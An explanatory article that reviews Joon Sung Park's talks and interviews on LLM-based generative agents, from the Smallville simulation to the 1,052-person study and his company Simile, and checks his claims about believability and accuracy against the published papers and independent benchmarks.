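# Joon Sung Park's talks and interviews on generative agents

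## 2023: Smallville and what Park meant by believable agents

Joon Sung Park is a computer scientist who simulates human behavior with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He became widely known in April 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town of 25 fictional characters that he and his colleagues built and tested in *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien et al., 2023). He later led a study that simulated 1,052 real people, and he now runs Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior. In 2023 he called his agents believable, meaning that their behavior looked plausible to an observer. From 2024 he also called them accurate, a harder standard because the agents must match what particular people answer or do.

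Park trained as an artist, mainly in painting, and expected to make a living from it. In *Simulation*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he explained that he turned to computing in college because he thought great artists often create their own medium and computation was the best one available. In 2020 he began a doctorate at Stanford University in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. His advisers, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, later founded Simile with him.

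Park explained Smallville to several audiences in 2023. He spoke first to PC Gamer, in the April interview *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'*. Two podcasts followed in June. TWIML AI's *Modeling Human Behavior with Generative Agents with Joon Park* (2023) dealt largely with memory and environment. The Gradient's *Joon Park* (2023), which ran more than two hours, also discussed whether agents can be too coherent to be believable. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, profiled the project in September in *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023). In November, Park, Casado and Smith (2023) discussed practical uses and ethics in *From Sims to Sapiens*, a panel at the venture capital firm a16z.

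### Poking a model at the right angle

Park usually starts by observing that LLMs learn from social media, Wikipedia and much of the web, and that this text contains a lot about how people talk to each other and do things. "If we poke them at the right angle," he told PC Gamer, they produce believable behavior. The right angle is a prompt that describes a person and a situation specifically enough for the model to continue the scene. He used almost the same words to Latent Space three years later.

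Park told Latent Space that he, Bernstein and Liang chose what to build by playing a "time machine game", in which they imagined looking back from ten years ahead and asked which application would have mattered most. Their answer was to recreate the world people live in. Personal assistants that run errands came a close second, but Park reasoned that a good assistant would first need a good model of its user.

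The first result was a tool for people who design online communities. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an LLM that predates ChatGPT, to fill an imaginary subreddit (a forum on Reddit) with members and conversations. The designer describes the forum's goal, its rules and about ten sample members. GPT-3 expands these into a thousand personas, then writes their posts and replies, including trolling. If the designer adds a rule against harsh feedback, the next batch of conversations contains fewer trolls, and the designer can then look for other problems.

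To test the tool, Park and colleagues regenerated 50 subreddits that had opened after GPT-3's release. They showed people one real and one generated conversation from each and asked which was real. People chose wrongly 41 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Sixteen designers also tried the tool on communities of their own and found uses and abuses they had not thought of. One who planned a forum for events around Pittsburgh saw simulated members looking for sightseeing companions. Park and colleagues state in the paper that the simulations aim only to widen the range of behavior a designer prepares for, not to predict what will happen.

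### How a generative agent works

Unlike the personas in the simulated subreddit, Smallville's 25 characters had a past. This separates a persona from a generative agent, Park's term for a software character that pairs an LLM with memory, reflection and planning to simulate a person's behavior. All 25 ran on the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT.

Words like "memory" and "planning" can be misunderstood, and PC Gamer asked Park how much sense they made. He answered that the agents plan in the way Mickey Mouse might be said to plan a tea party, with everyone understanding that Mickey is a fictional character "and nothing beyond that". Park and colleagues give a similar warning in the paper, where they compare the agents to animated Disney characters and say they have no genuine agency. Researchers on "believable agents" had borrowed the ideal of an illusion of life from Disney animation decades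 earlier, and Park was reviving their project. Verbs like "plan" have the same limited meaning below.

The engineering problem was that an agent perceives more than fits in a language model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). An agent perceives everything within a set radius, including itself and even an idle cup on a table. Park told PC Gamer that half a day of these perceptions would not fit in GPT-4's context window at the time, and that ChatGPT's would not hold even an hour. Summaries did not solve the problem. When the team condensed all the experiences of Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the town's cafe, and asked what she was passionate about, the answer was a bland one about collaboration and cleanliness. The architecture therefore has to select which experiences to give the model.

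Each observation enters a memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". Before an agent acts or speaks, the software scores every entry in that list for three properties:

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the LLM assigns when the memory forms. Tidying a room gets a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8.
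- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

It then rescales each property so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α's) to 1. The top-scoring memories go into the prompt, as many as fit. Suppose that someone asks Isabella what she is looking forward to, and that she has three memories, with invented values:

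| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled values, in the same order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the Valentine's Day party | 10 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.75 + 1 + 1 | 2.75 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 40 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.33 | 0.83 |

The recency of the party memory, for instance, is 0.995¹⁰, or 0.951. The refrigerator memory has a recency of 0.995 and the memory of Maria's chemistry test has 0.818, so the party's rescaled value is (0.951 − 0.818) / (0.995 − 0.818), or 0.75. The party memory scores highest by a wide margin, and Isabella talks about the party. But the refrigerator ranks above the chemistry test only because it is more recent. Rescaling stretches a modest difference in recency across the whole range from 0 to 1, so a trivial recent event can outrank an older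 and more useful one.

Without reflection, an agent can retrieve its observations but doesn't draw broader conclusions from them. The team asked Klaus Mueller, a student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with. With only raw observations, he picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbor he ran into most often but barely knew. He picked Maria Lopez, who shares his interest in research, when he had reflections to draw on as well. Reflection starts whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The software gives the LLM the agent's latest 100 memories and asks which three high-level questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question and has the LLM draw conclusions that cite their evidence, for example that Klaus is dedicated to his research. These conclusions go back into the memory stream, where later reflections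 can build on them.

Planning keeps an agent's actions consistent over time. An LLM that chooses Klaus's actions one at a time sends him to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, because each choice is plausible on its own. So the software first has the LLM draft the day in five to eight broad chunks, then split these into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The software also stores the plan in the agent's memory. At each time step, the LLM receives the agent's new observations and either continues the plan or has the agent react. If the agent reacts, the LLM rewrites the plan from that point on. If the reaction is to talk to someone, the LLM writes the conversation line by line, drawing on what each speaker remembers about the other.

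### What the raters ranked

To find out whether these parts mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of two game days. They asked 25 questions in five categories, covering self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. One question about reactions was "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" They tested the full architecture and three reduced versions: one without reflection, one without reflection or planning, and one without any access to the memory stream. The last version represented earlier LLM-based agents, including the personas of the subreddit tool. For a human baseline, the team hired one crowdworker per agent to watch a replay of that agent's life, read its memories and answer in character.

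One hundred people recruited online then each watched a replay of one agent, with access to its memories, and ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The team converted the ranks into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rank players, which is related to the Elo system in chess.

| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
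| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers in character | 22.95 |
| Without any memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. On TrueSkill's default settings, the full architecture's lead over the crowdworkers means it would win about seven of every eight head-to-head comparisons. Park and colleagues also report an effect size of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom versions. This makes the gap sound larger than it is, because TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, whereas an ordinary effect size uses the spread of the judgments themselves.

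The ranking is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning each make an agent's answers more convincing, but much weaker evidence that agents are as convincing as people. The crowdworkers were strangers improvising answers as Smallville's characters. Park checked only one answer from each worker for minimum quality, and other workers then redid four of the 25 sets. Park and his coauthors warn in the paper that this baseline does not represent the best human performance.

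The interviews also revealed memory failures. Rajiv Patel said he had not been following the local election, although he had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor. Tom Moreno knew what he meant to discuss at Isabella's party but was unsure whether there was a party. Agents rarely invented things outright, but they more often embellished what they knew. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her, and Yuriko said her neighbor Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Agents also made mistakes in the town. They walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because they assumed it held several people, as dorm bathrooms usually do. They also entered shops after closing time and started having lunch in the bar.

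### The Valentine's Day party

Park and the press tell the story of the party at Isabella's cafe more often than any other, but the researchers wrote parts of it themselves. They gave Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and set its date and hours (5 to 7 p.m.). They wrote Maria's crush on Klaus into her description. They also made Sam a candidate for mayor and gave every character an occupation and existing relationships.

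The rest came out of the simulation. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating with Maria's help. That night Maria invited Klaus, who accepted. By the end of the two days, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight knew that Sam was running. The team traced each claim of knowledge to an actual conversation. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222, though knowing of someone is a weak tie.

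Five of the 12 invited agents came. When the team questioned the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, including Rajiv, a painter busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. Summaries tend to overstate the turnout. PC Gamer wrote in its introduction that "the invitees" arrived at the correct time, and Stanford HAI wrote that "many" of them did.

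Accounts of how the party started vary more. The paper's abstract attributes the whole episode to a single notion that a user specified, which leaves out Maria's crush. Stanford HAI correctly reported that the researchers had suggested the party to one character. Park was also careful in April 2023, when he told PC Gamer that the team knew of Maria's crush beforehand but "didn't expect Maria to ask Klaus out". He also said the team had hoped other agents would attend and was surprised when they did.

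By 2026 Park was telling the story differently. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he described Isabella as a cafe owner who thinks to herself that a Valentine's Day party would be great. He didn't mention that the researchers had given her the idea. In his account, Klaus received an invitation and decided to ask his crush out. In the paper, Maria had the crush and asked Klaus to go with her, though Klaus did tell the team in an interview that Isabella had invited him. Park also said on the podcast that some agents had forgotten their invitations, which could describe the four who made no plan to attend but not the three who had other commitments.

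Mixing up Maria and Klaus is an easy mistake to make about an old project. Leaving out the seed instruction is more serious, because it changes what the experiment appears to demonstrate. Smallville showed that an instruction given to one agent can spread through a dozen conversations and still bring five others to the right place at the right time. It didn't show agents taking the initiative to plan a social event. The coordination was still new for LLM-based characters in 2023, and it could have failed at many points. But it happened in a single run of two simulated days, which took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars, so readers can't tell from the paper how often a party would succeed.

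### Too polite to be people

The fault Park discussed most in 2023 was that the agents tended to be too polite and agreeable. While Isabella was preparing her party, other agents kept suggesting additions, such as a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These had nothing to do with her character, but she rarely said no, and in time she described herself as very interested in literature. Mei Lin greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good to talk to him, as always. There was still some friction, as when Tom told Isabella that he disliked Sam Moore and thought him out of touch.

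Park attributed the agents' politeness to the model's training. He told PC Gamer that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences to be helpful and inoffensive, whereas people have conflicts and arguments, "and those are a part of our believable experience." The politeness was believable in some cases and went too far in others. Unusual Ventures' *Autonomous AI agents could change the world* (2023), an investor's write-up of a session with him that August, describes the same trade-off between safety and believability. He left open whether anyone should build models that behave worse for the sake of realism. His explanation is plausible, but the Smallville study did not test it. All 25 agents ran on one model, and Park and colleagues leave the comparison of different models to future work. They write more cautiously of "possible effects" of this training.

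The agents' politeness also bears on a larger claim Park made to Stanford HAI. He said the team had designed nothing at the level of society, and he compared the result to falling dominoes: "If you create believable individual agents, collectively they should also behave like humans." This would follow if the agents' errors were independent and tended to cancel out, but every agent in Smallville ran on the same model and leaned the same way. One agreeable host is believable, but a town where hardly anyone refuses anything is not. A researcher who used it to study how rumors or fashions spread would probably find them spreading too easily.

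### Why believable does not mean accurate

None of this matters much for a video game, where a character only has to convince the player. But Park told Stanford HAI that he was less interested in games than in social science, where simulated crowds might show how members of an online forum are likely to respond to a measure against disinformation. That would be a prediction about real people, which a believability rating cannot support.

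The simplest reason is that Smallville's Isabella, Klaus and Rajiv are invented characters, so there were no true answers to check theirs against. The raters could judge whether an answer suited the character and agreed with its memories, but many incompatible answers pass that test. Rajiv declined the party because of his show, and it would have been just as believable if he had gone. Predicting behavior means working out which of the two a real painter would do, and how many painters out of a hundred would do the other.

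The ranking also supports this. Raters put the full architecture above answers written by humans, so they were rewarding more than resemblance to what a person would write. Good recall and consistent detail probably explain much of the high ranking, since the raters could see the agent's memories. An agent could excel at both and still be wrong about the person it stands for. Ranking five sets of answers also does not measure how good the best set was.

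In 2023 Park mostly kept to the narrower claim that the agents were believable. "Believable" is in the first sentence of the paper's abstract, and the Mickey Mouse comparison makes sense only for a standard that fictional characters can meet. His boldest statement that year, to Stanford HAI, was that the team had shown it could create agents "that can behave like humans in an open setting". That goes beyond the evidence, which was 100 rankings of interview answers and two game days in a hand-drawn town. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that after the early simulations his team still had to validate that they were "actually accurate in practice". That required agents modeled on real people, whose own answers to the same questions could be compared with the agents' answers.

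## 2024 and 2025: the study of 1,052 people and the claim of accuracy

"If you're designing a new policy, you want your simulations to be accurate," Park said in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could meet that standard. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans, built an agent of each one and compared the agent's answers with the person's own.

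The figures depend on the version of the paper. The well-known 85 percent comes from the first version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which appeared in November 2024. A later revision removed some test questions and added agents built from survey answers. The latest version, from November 2026, also replaces OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model behind the original agents, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

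### Two hours of life story

Each agent started from a two-hour conversation about the person's life, which could bring up things a questionnaire's designers hadn't thought to ask about. Park explained the choice in an MIT Technology Review story, which ISPR's *AI can now create a replica of your personality* (2024) reposted. He had noticed how much listeners knew about him after long podcast interviews. He also gave the example of someone whose recovery from cancer would reveal a lot about how they might think and act. Two years later he told Latent Space that childhood memories, traumas and first loves are "quite informative in ways that's really hard to predict".

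Park and colleagues shortened the interview script of the American Voices Project, a national interview study, to fit two hours. Because other researchers had written the script, the team could not tailor it to the tests that followed. It first asks for the person's life story, then covers subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. An AI interviewer, named Isabella like Smallville's cafe owner, read the 99 scripted questions aloud and added about 82 follow-up questions per interview. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, Isabella could ask about favorite trails. Each participant said about 6,500 words.

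A recruitment firm found the participants in the summer of 2024 through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. They received $60 for the first session and $30 for a second one two weeks later. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first session and 1,052 of them completed the second. Early accounts described the sample as representative of the US population, but the latest revision describes it more accurately as a "nonprobability quota sample". The sample resembles the country in the categories covered by the quotas, but everyone in it had joined a survey panel, talked to an AI for two hours and returned for the second session. Such people may well answer more consistently than those who dropped out.

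In the original design, GPT-4o received the whole interview transcript and notes on it. To make the notes, the team had the model reread the interview as a psychologist, a behavioral economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and write up to 20 observations in each role. One note written as the political scientist described a Republican who agreed with his party on immigration but supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. For each test question, the software added the notes from the most relevant role. GPT-4o then described the kind of person who would choose each option, weighed the options for this participant and predicted the answer. The Claude version drops the notes and the prescribed steps.

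### The four tests

Participants took the same tests in both sessions, and the agents predicted their answers. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, supplied most of the questions about attitudes. A 44-item questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Participants also played five economic games with real money. In one, a participant received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In another, four people each had $4 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally. The last test consisted of five published randomized controlled trials, which assign people to conditions at random so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition.

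In the first version, the interview agents scored 0.85 on the survey, 0.80 on personality and 0.66 on the games. These scores are relative to how well people reproduced their own answers. The revised version compares five kinds of agent on the same scale, all running on GPT-4o:

| Agent built from | General Social Survey | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.65 |
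| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Park's case for interviews is stronger on personality than on opinions. Agents given a person's answers to other survey questions predicted opinions about as well as agents given a two-hour interview. The comparison somewhat favors the survey agents, because they could see answers to closely related questions. An agent predicting someone's view of premarital sex, for instance, might already know their view of sex between teenagers. On personality, the interview agents clearly beat the survey agents, but agents given a single paragraph came within 0.05 of the interview agents. In the latest version, richer data did not improve predictions on the economic games, the only one of the three individual-level tests with money at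 stake.

Park also told Stanford HAI that interviews make the models less likely to fall back on generalizations about race. The survey results support him, though the effect is small. Park and colleagues report that the accuracy gap between racial groups was 3.3 percentage points for agents built from demographics and 2.1 points for those built from interviews. The gap between political ideologies fell from 12.4 points to 7.9.

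In the experiments, the agents and the human participants each reproduced four of the five published effects. The humans did not reproduce an effect concerning dehumanization. They were no more willing to harm a stranger described only as "a man" than one with a name and a personality. The agents' results are encouraging, but five experiments are few, and agents can match an average effect without being right about any individual. The original studies had also been in print for seven years or more, so GPT-4o may have learned their results in training.

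### What the 85 percent measures

People don't answer surveys consistently, and Park and colleagues did not want to penalize an agent for failing to predict a changeable answer. Their main measure was therefore normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the agent matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

Suppose a person answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of those answers two weeks later. An agent that matches 68 of the person's answers has a normalized accuracy of 68/80, or 0.85, although 32 of its answers are wrong. The real figures in the revised version are close to these. The interview agents matched 65.7 percent of answers and participants repeated 79.5 percent of their own, which gives 0.83.

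The benchmark is fair, but an agent can score above 1, so a score of 1 does not mean that nothing is left to predict. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, their answers on two occasions will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. An agent that always gives the usual answer will be right 90 percent of the time, and dividing 90 by 82 gives a normalized accuracy of 1.10.

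In the revision, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.83, and the team removed 24 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay while they were growing up. An interview agent could look up the answers to these questions instead of inferring them. The team found the duplicates by having a language model compare 54,694 pairs of questions and checking its matches by hand. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, uses the original figures to put the interview's advantage over demographics at roughly 15 points, but in the revision it is nine. Removing the duplicates probably explains part of this decrease, since 15 of the 24 asked for personal facts, such as religion and employment, that a participant would have mentioned in the interview.

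It also helps to know how well an agent would score if it knew nothing about the person. The latest version gives that figure, along with raw accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Prediction based on | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's own paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
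| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a normalized accuracy of about 0.75. Demographics add one percentage point to that, and an interview adds ten. The interview agents thus cover half the distance between this baseline and matching each person's own consistency, and the combined agents cover two thirds. That is an achievement, and it shows that the interviews carry information about individuals, but it is less than "85 percent" suggests. In this version, Park and colleagues report raw accuracy in the main text and put the normalized figures in the supplement, "for clearer understanding".

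A newer model raised the interview agents' score only a little, from 65.7 percent with GPT-4o to 68.5 percent with Claude Opus 5.5. Both scores are measured against the second session's answers.

### How the figure was retold

Most readers saw the 85 percent figure without the division behind it. MIT Technology Review called the results of people and agents "85% similar". Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next* described their survey results as "on average, 85 percent identical". A reader of either phrase would think that an agent gets about 15 answers in 100 wrong, but the true number is more than twice that.

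Park told Latent Space in 2026 that the agents had reproduced people's "behaviors and attitudes" 85 percent as well as the people themselves did. He keeps the division but overstates what the figure covers, since it comes from the General Social Survey alone. That survey does ask people to report some of their behavior, so the phrase has some basis, but the games recorded actual decisions about money, and the agents scored 0.66 on those.

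In the same interview he said that frontier models score around 50 to 60 percent on the general population, and that people get excited when that rises to 85. He did not say whether the two numbers use the same scale. In his own study, Claude Opus 5.5 matches 60.4 percent of survey answers when given only demographics, or about 76 percent once normalized. If he was comparing a raw percentage with a normalized one, much of the difference comes from the normalization.

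The research team has been more guarded in writing for policymakers. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief on the study, cautions that current architectures "must cover some distance before their use is reliable". Park also spoke on the subject at TED AI in San Francisco, in a talk called "A Simulation of Human Reality, Powered by AI". TEDAI's *Joon Sung Park* gives no date or summary of the talk, but it describes him as a doctoral student, which suggests a date before Simile's launch.

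### A reporter questions his own agent

In March 2025 a reporter for Scientific American spent nearly two hours telling Isabella his life story. A week later, he and Park took turns questioning the resulting agent on a video call. The agent correctly said that the reporter's family had dogs when he was growing up, though he had told Isabella only that his parents and sister have dogs now and that he had spent his childhood camping in the Colorado mountains. When the reporter asked for an embarrassing memory, the agent described losing its balance while dancing at a college party and falling onto a table of snacks, which had never happened. Park told him that when the agent lacks the facts, "it will try to make its best guess."

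Both answers came from the same habit of guessing. Guessing is the right strategy in a multiple-choice survey, where every question has an answer and a blank gets no credit, but in conversation a guess about someone's past becomes a false memory that the listener can't tell from a fact the person supplied. A high score on the General Social Survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

The reporter was most impressed when the agent advised his past self to "embrace uncertainty a bit more", which echoed what he had written in his journal the day before. But many people would recognize themselves in that advice, and he had no other person's agent to compare it with. Overall, he felt that he had met a two-dimensional version of himself. Michael Bernstein, Park's adviser, told him that two hours don't come close to capturing a whole person but seem to be enough "to gather a sense of your attitudes".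 That fairly summarizes what the survey scores support. As *Identity from the Outside* points out, the study compared recorded answers and did not ask people who knew the participants well to judge their agents.

### The Columbia mega-study

The largest independent test gave much weaker results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies, most designed by researchers at Columbia University, on subjects including hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. The studies tested digital twins, which are agents built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. Each twin was given its person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The 1,784 people then took part in the new studies, and the researchers compared their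 responses with those of their twins on 164 outcomes.

Their accuracy measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Random answers therefore score quite well. The researchers also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's responses and their twins', which measures how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

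| Twin built from | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 is well within chance. Their correlation was higher but still weak at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' answers also varied too little from one another, relied on stereotypes and were more rational than people's.

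These correlations look much worse than the 0.78 that Park's interview agents achieved on personality before normalization, but the two numbers measure different things. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five trait scores with the agent's five predictions. If most people score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, an agent that gives everyone this typical profile will correlate well with nearly every individual, even though it can't tell any two of them apart. Peng and colleagues took one outcome at a time and compared across people, so predicting the same typical profile for everyone wouldn't raise the correlation. Their test is harder, and more relevant to anyone who wants to know which people will respond to a message or a product.

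The tasks were harder too. Park's agents predicted answers to a long-running opinion survey after an interview that covered some of the same topics. The Columbia twins had to apply information about someone's personality and preferences to new situations. In an earlier test, using held-out questions from the original data collection, these twins had reached 88 percent of people's own consistency, slightly above Park's figure. Yet they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans, and in the new studies they did barely better than predictions based on demographics. A high normalized score on familiar questions therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar ones.

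The mega-study doesn't refute Park's result. On exact survey answers, his interview agents beat agents built from demographics by nine percentage points in the latest version, far too much to be chance in a sample this size. The personality scores suggest that his interviews may also contain useful information that questionnaires lack. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, because each Columbia twin had about 128,000 characters of material, more than a typical interview transcript. Running interview agents through the Columbia studies would settle the matter directly. Peng and colleagues have published their data and code, but they note that Park's data are not public, which makes his result harder for outsiders to examine.

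Many users of simulation care more about averages than about individuals. In the Columbia studies, individual errors often didn't cancel out in the average. The twins' average response differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes, and the typical gap was 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that surveying about ten real people would have given an equally good average.

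## 2026: Simile and the forecast of simulating whole societies

In February 2026 Simile announced $100 million in funding, in a round led by the venture capital firm Index Ventures. In July it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Park now speaks as a chief executive with investors and customers, so his claims about simulation are also claims about a product. Outsiders can't check most of what he says about Simile's own models. He explained the company's approach at greatest length to Sequoia Capital in June and to Latent Space in August.

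Simile sells access to simulated groups of people. A customer names a population, such as Californians in their 20s and 30s. Simile recruits and pays real members of that group, collects data from them and builds agents that represent them. The customer can then ask the agents questions, show them an advertisement or send them through a website. The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of these agents in the autumn of 2025 to study how to get patients to take their medicine, according to Dina. The polling company Gallup helps Simile reach people and also uses agents in place of unavailable panel members. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) names Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront as customers too. Most customers start with concept testing, comparing reactions to several product ideas or messages.

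### Why Park wants a different kind of model

Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked Park why it wasn't enough for a company to tell ChatGPT or Claude to answer as a 34-year-old woman in a big city. Park pointed to the say-do gap, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do. LLMs learn mostly from web text, which records opinions and self-descriptions far more often than actions.

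He also objects to AI companies training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to be rational and to solve problems that have right answers. He told Latent Space that while at Stanford, he lived about 40 minutes' walk from campus. A model asked to get him home would probably call an Uber or look up the bus, but he usually walked because it helped him think. A good simulation has to reproduce habits like this, as well as people's mistakes.

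Simile therefore trains its own models on three kinds of data. One is still life-story interviews. Observed behavior, such as purchase records, shows how often people do things. Randomized controlled trials (RCTs) show what makes them act differently, and Park considers the trials perhaps the most important. Purchase records may show that coffee drinkers work late, but only an experiment can separate the effect of the coffee from the habits of the people who drink it. Simile runs its own trials and tries to make the choices real, for example by giving participants what they buy in an experimental online shop.

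Park told Sequoia Capital that the current approach to building models has "sort of plateaued" at simulating people. He told Latent Space that frontier models score 50 to 60 percent on the general population but sometimes only 20 to 30 percent on niche groups and topics. He didn't name the questions or models behind these figures, so they are evidence of little more than Simile's opinion of its competitors.

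### Have frontier models plateaued?

Independent tests support part of this argument, but they show slow improvement rather than a plateau. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 LLMs on 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries. A model scores 100 if it predicts exactly what share of people chose each answer, and 0 if it does no better than assuming that all answers are equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Within each model family, larger models generally did better, and each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points.

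Park's criticism of rational models gets mixed support from the same benchmark. Giving models more time to reason didn't help, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when it was told to think step by step. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them where people disagree most. Models also predicted stated opinions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas, which is consistent with the say-do gap, though those choices were hypothetical too. But across eight models, those that did better on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning also tended to simulate people better, with a correlation of 0.94 between their scores on that test and on SimBench.

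His figures for niche groups also seem to show a larger drop than Hu and colleagues measured. When they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a specific demographic group instead of the general population, its score fell by about 3 points. The largest average drop, for groups defined by how religious they are, was about 10 points. They had chosen questions on which groups differ. But Simile's customers may ask about much narrower groups, such as buyers of one product.

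The most direct test of the plateau claim comes from Park's former university. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found that predictions of survey answers, choices in psychology experiments and changes in people's lives all improved steadily with computing power. But they expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the psychology experiments, including some on risk-taking and on how people carry lessons from one task to another. Their models had at most 70 billion parameters and had not gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Park blames that training for much of the problem, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude has plateaued.

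Large models do less well when tested on records of real behavior. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29.98 at predicting yes-or-no actions in online shopping, below the older DeepSeek-V3 at 33.31. People shown the same records predicted better than the models. This task is closer to what Simile sells than an opinion survey is, and the results are the best evidence here that general ability doesn't reliably carry over to predicting what people do.

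### Does training on experiments help?

Park told Latent Space that his team followed up the study of 1,052 people by training a model on experiments from the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers register studies in advance. The published paper that fits his description is *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Park coauthored. It used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments from a US program called Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences.

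The team trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The models had to predict each participant's answer from their demographics and what they had read. The researchers measured accuracy for individuals, with partial credit for near misses, and the error in the overall distribution of answers. For the distribution, they used the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers lie on the scale.

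| Prediction by | Distribution error | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.161 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | not applicable |

Training gave a small open model the lowest distribution error in the table, although GPT-4o came within 0.010 of it with only five examples. The trained model's accuracy for individuals fell. This can happen because a model that reproduces how much people vary will often assign an unusual answer to the wrong person, while one that always predicts a middling answer misses the variation but is rarely far off for anyone. Park told Latent Space that the paper's results were geared more toward individuals, but its main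 gain is for groups. Another training method raised individual accuracy to 74.0, with a distribution error of 0.181.

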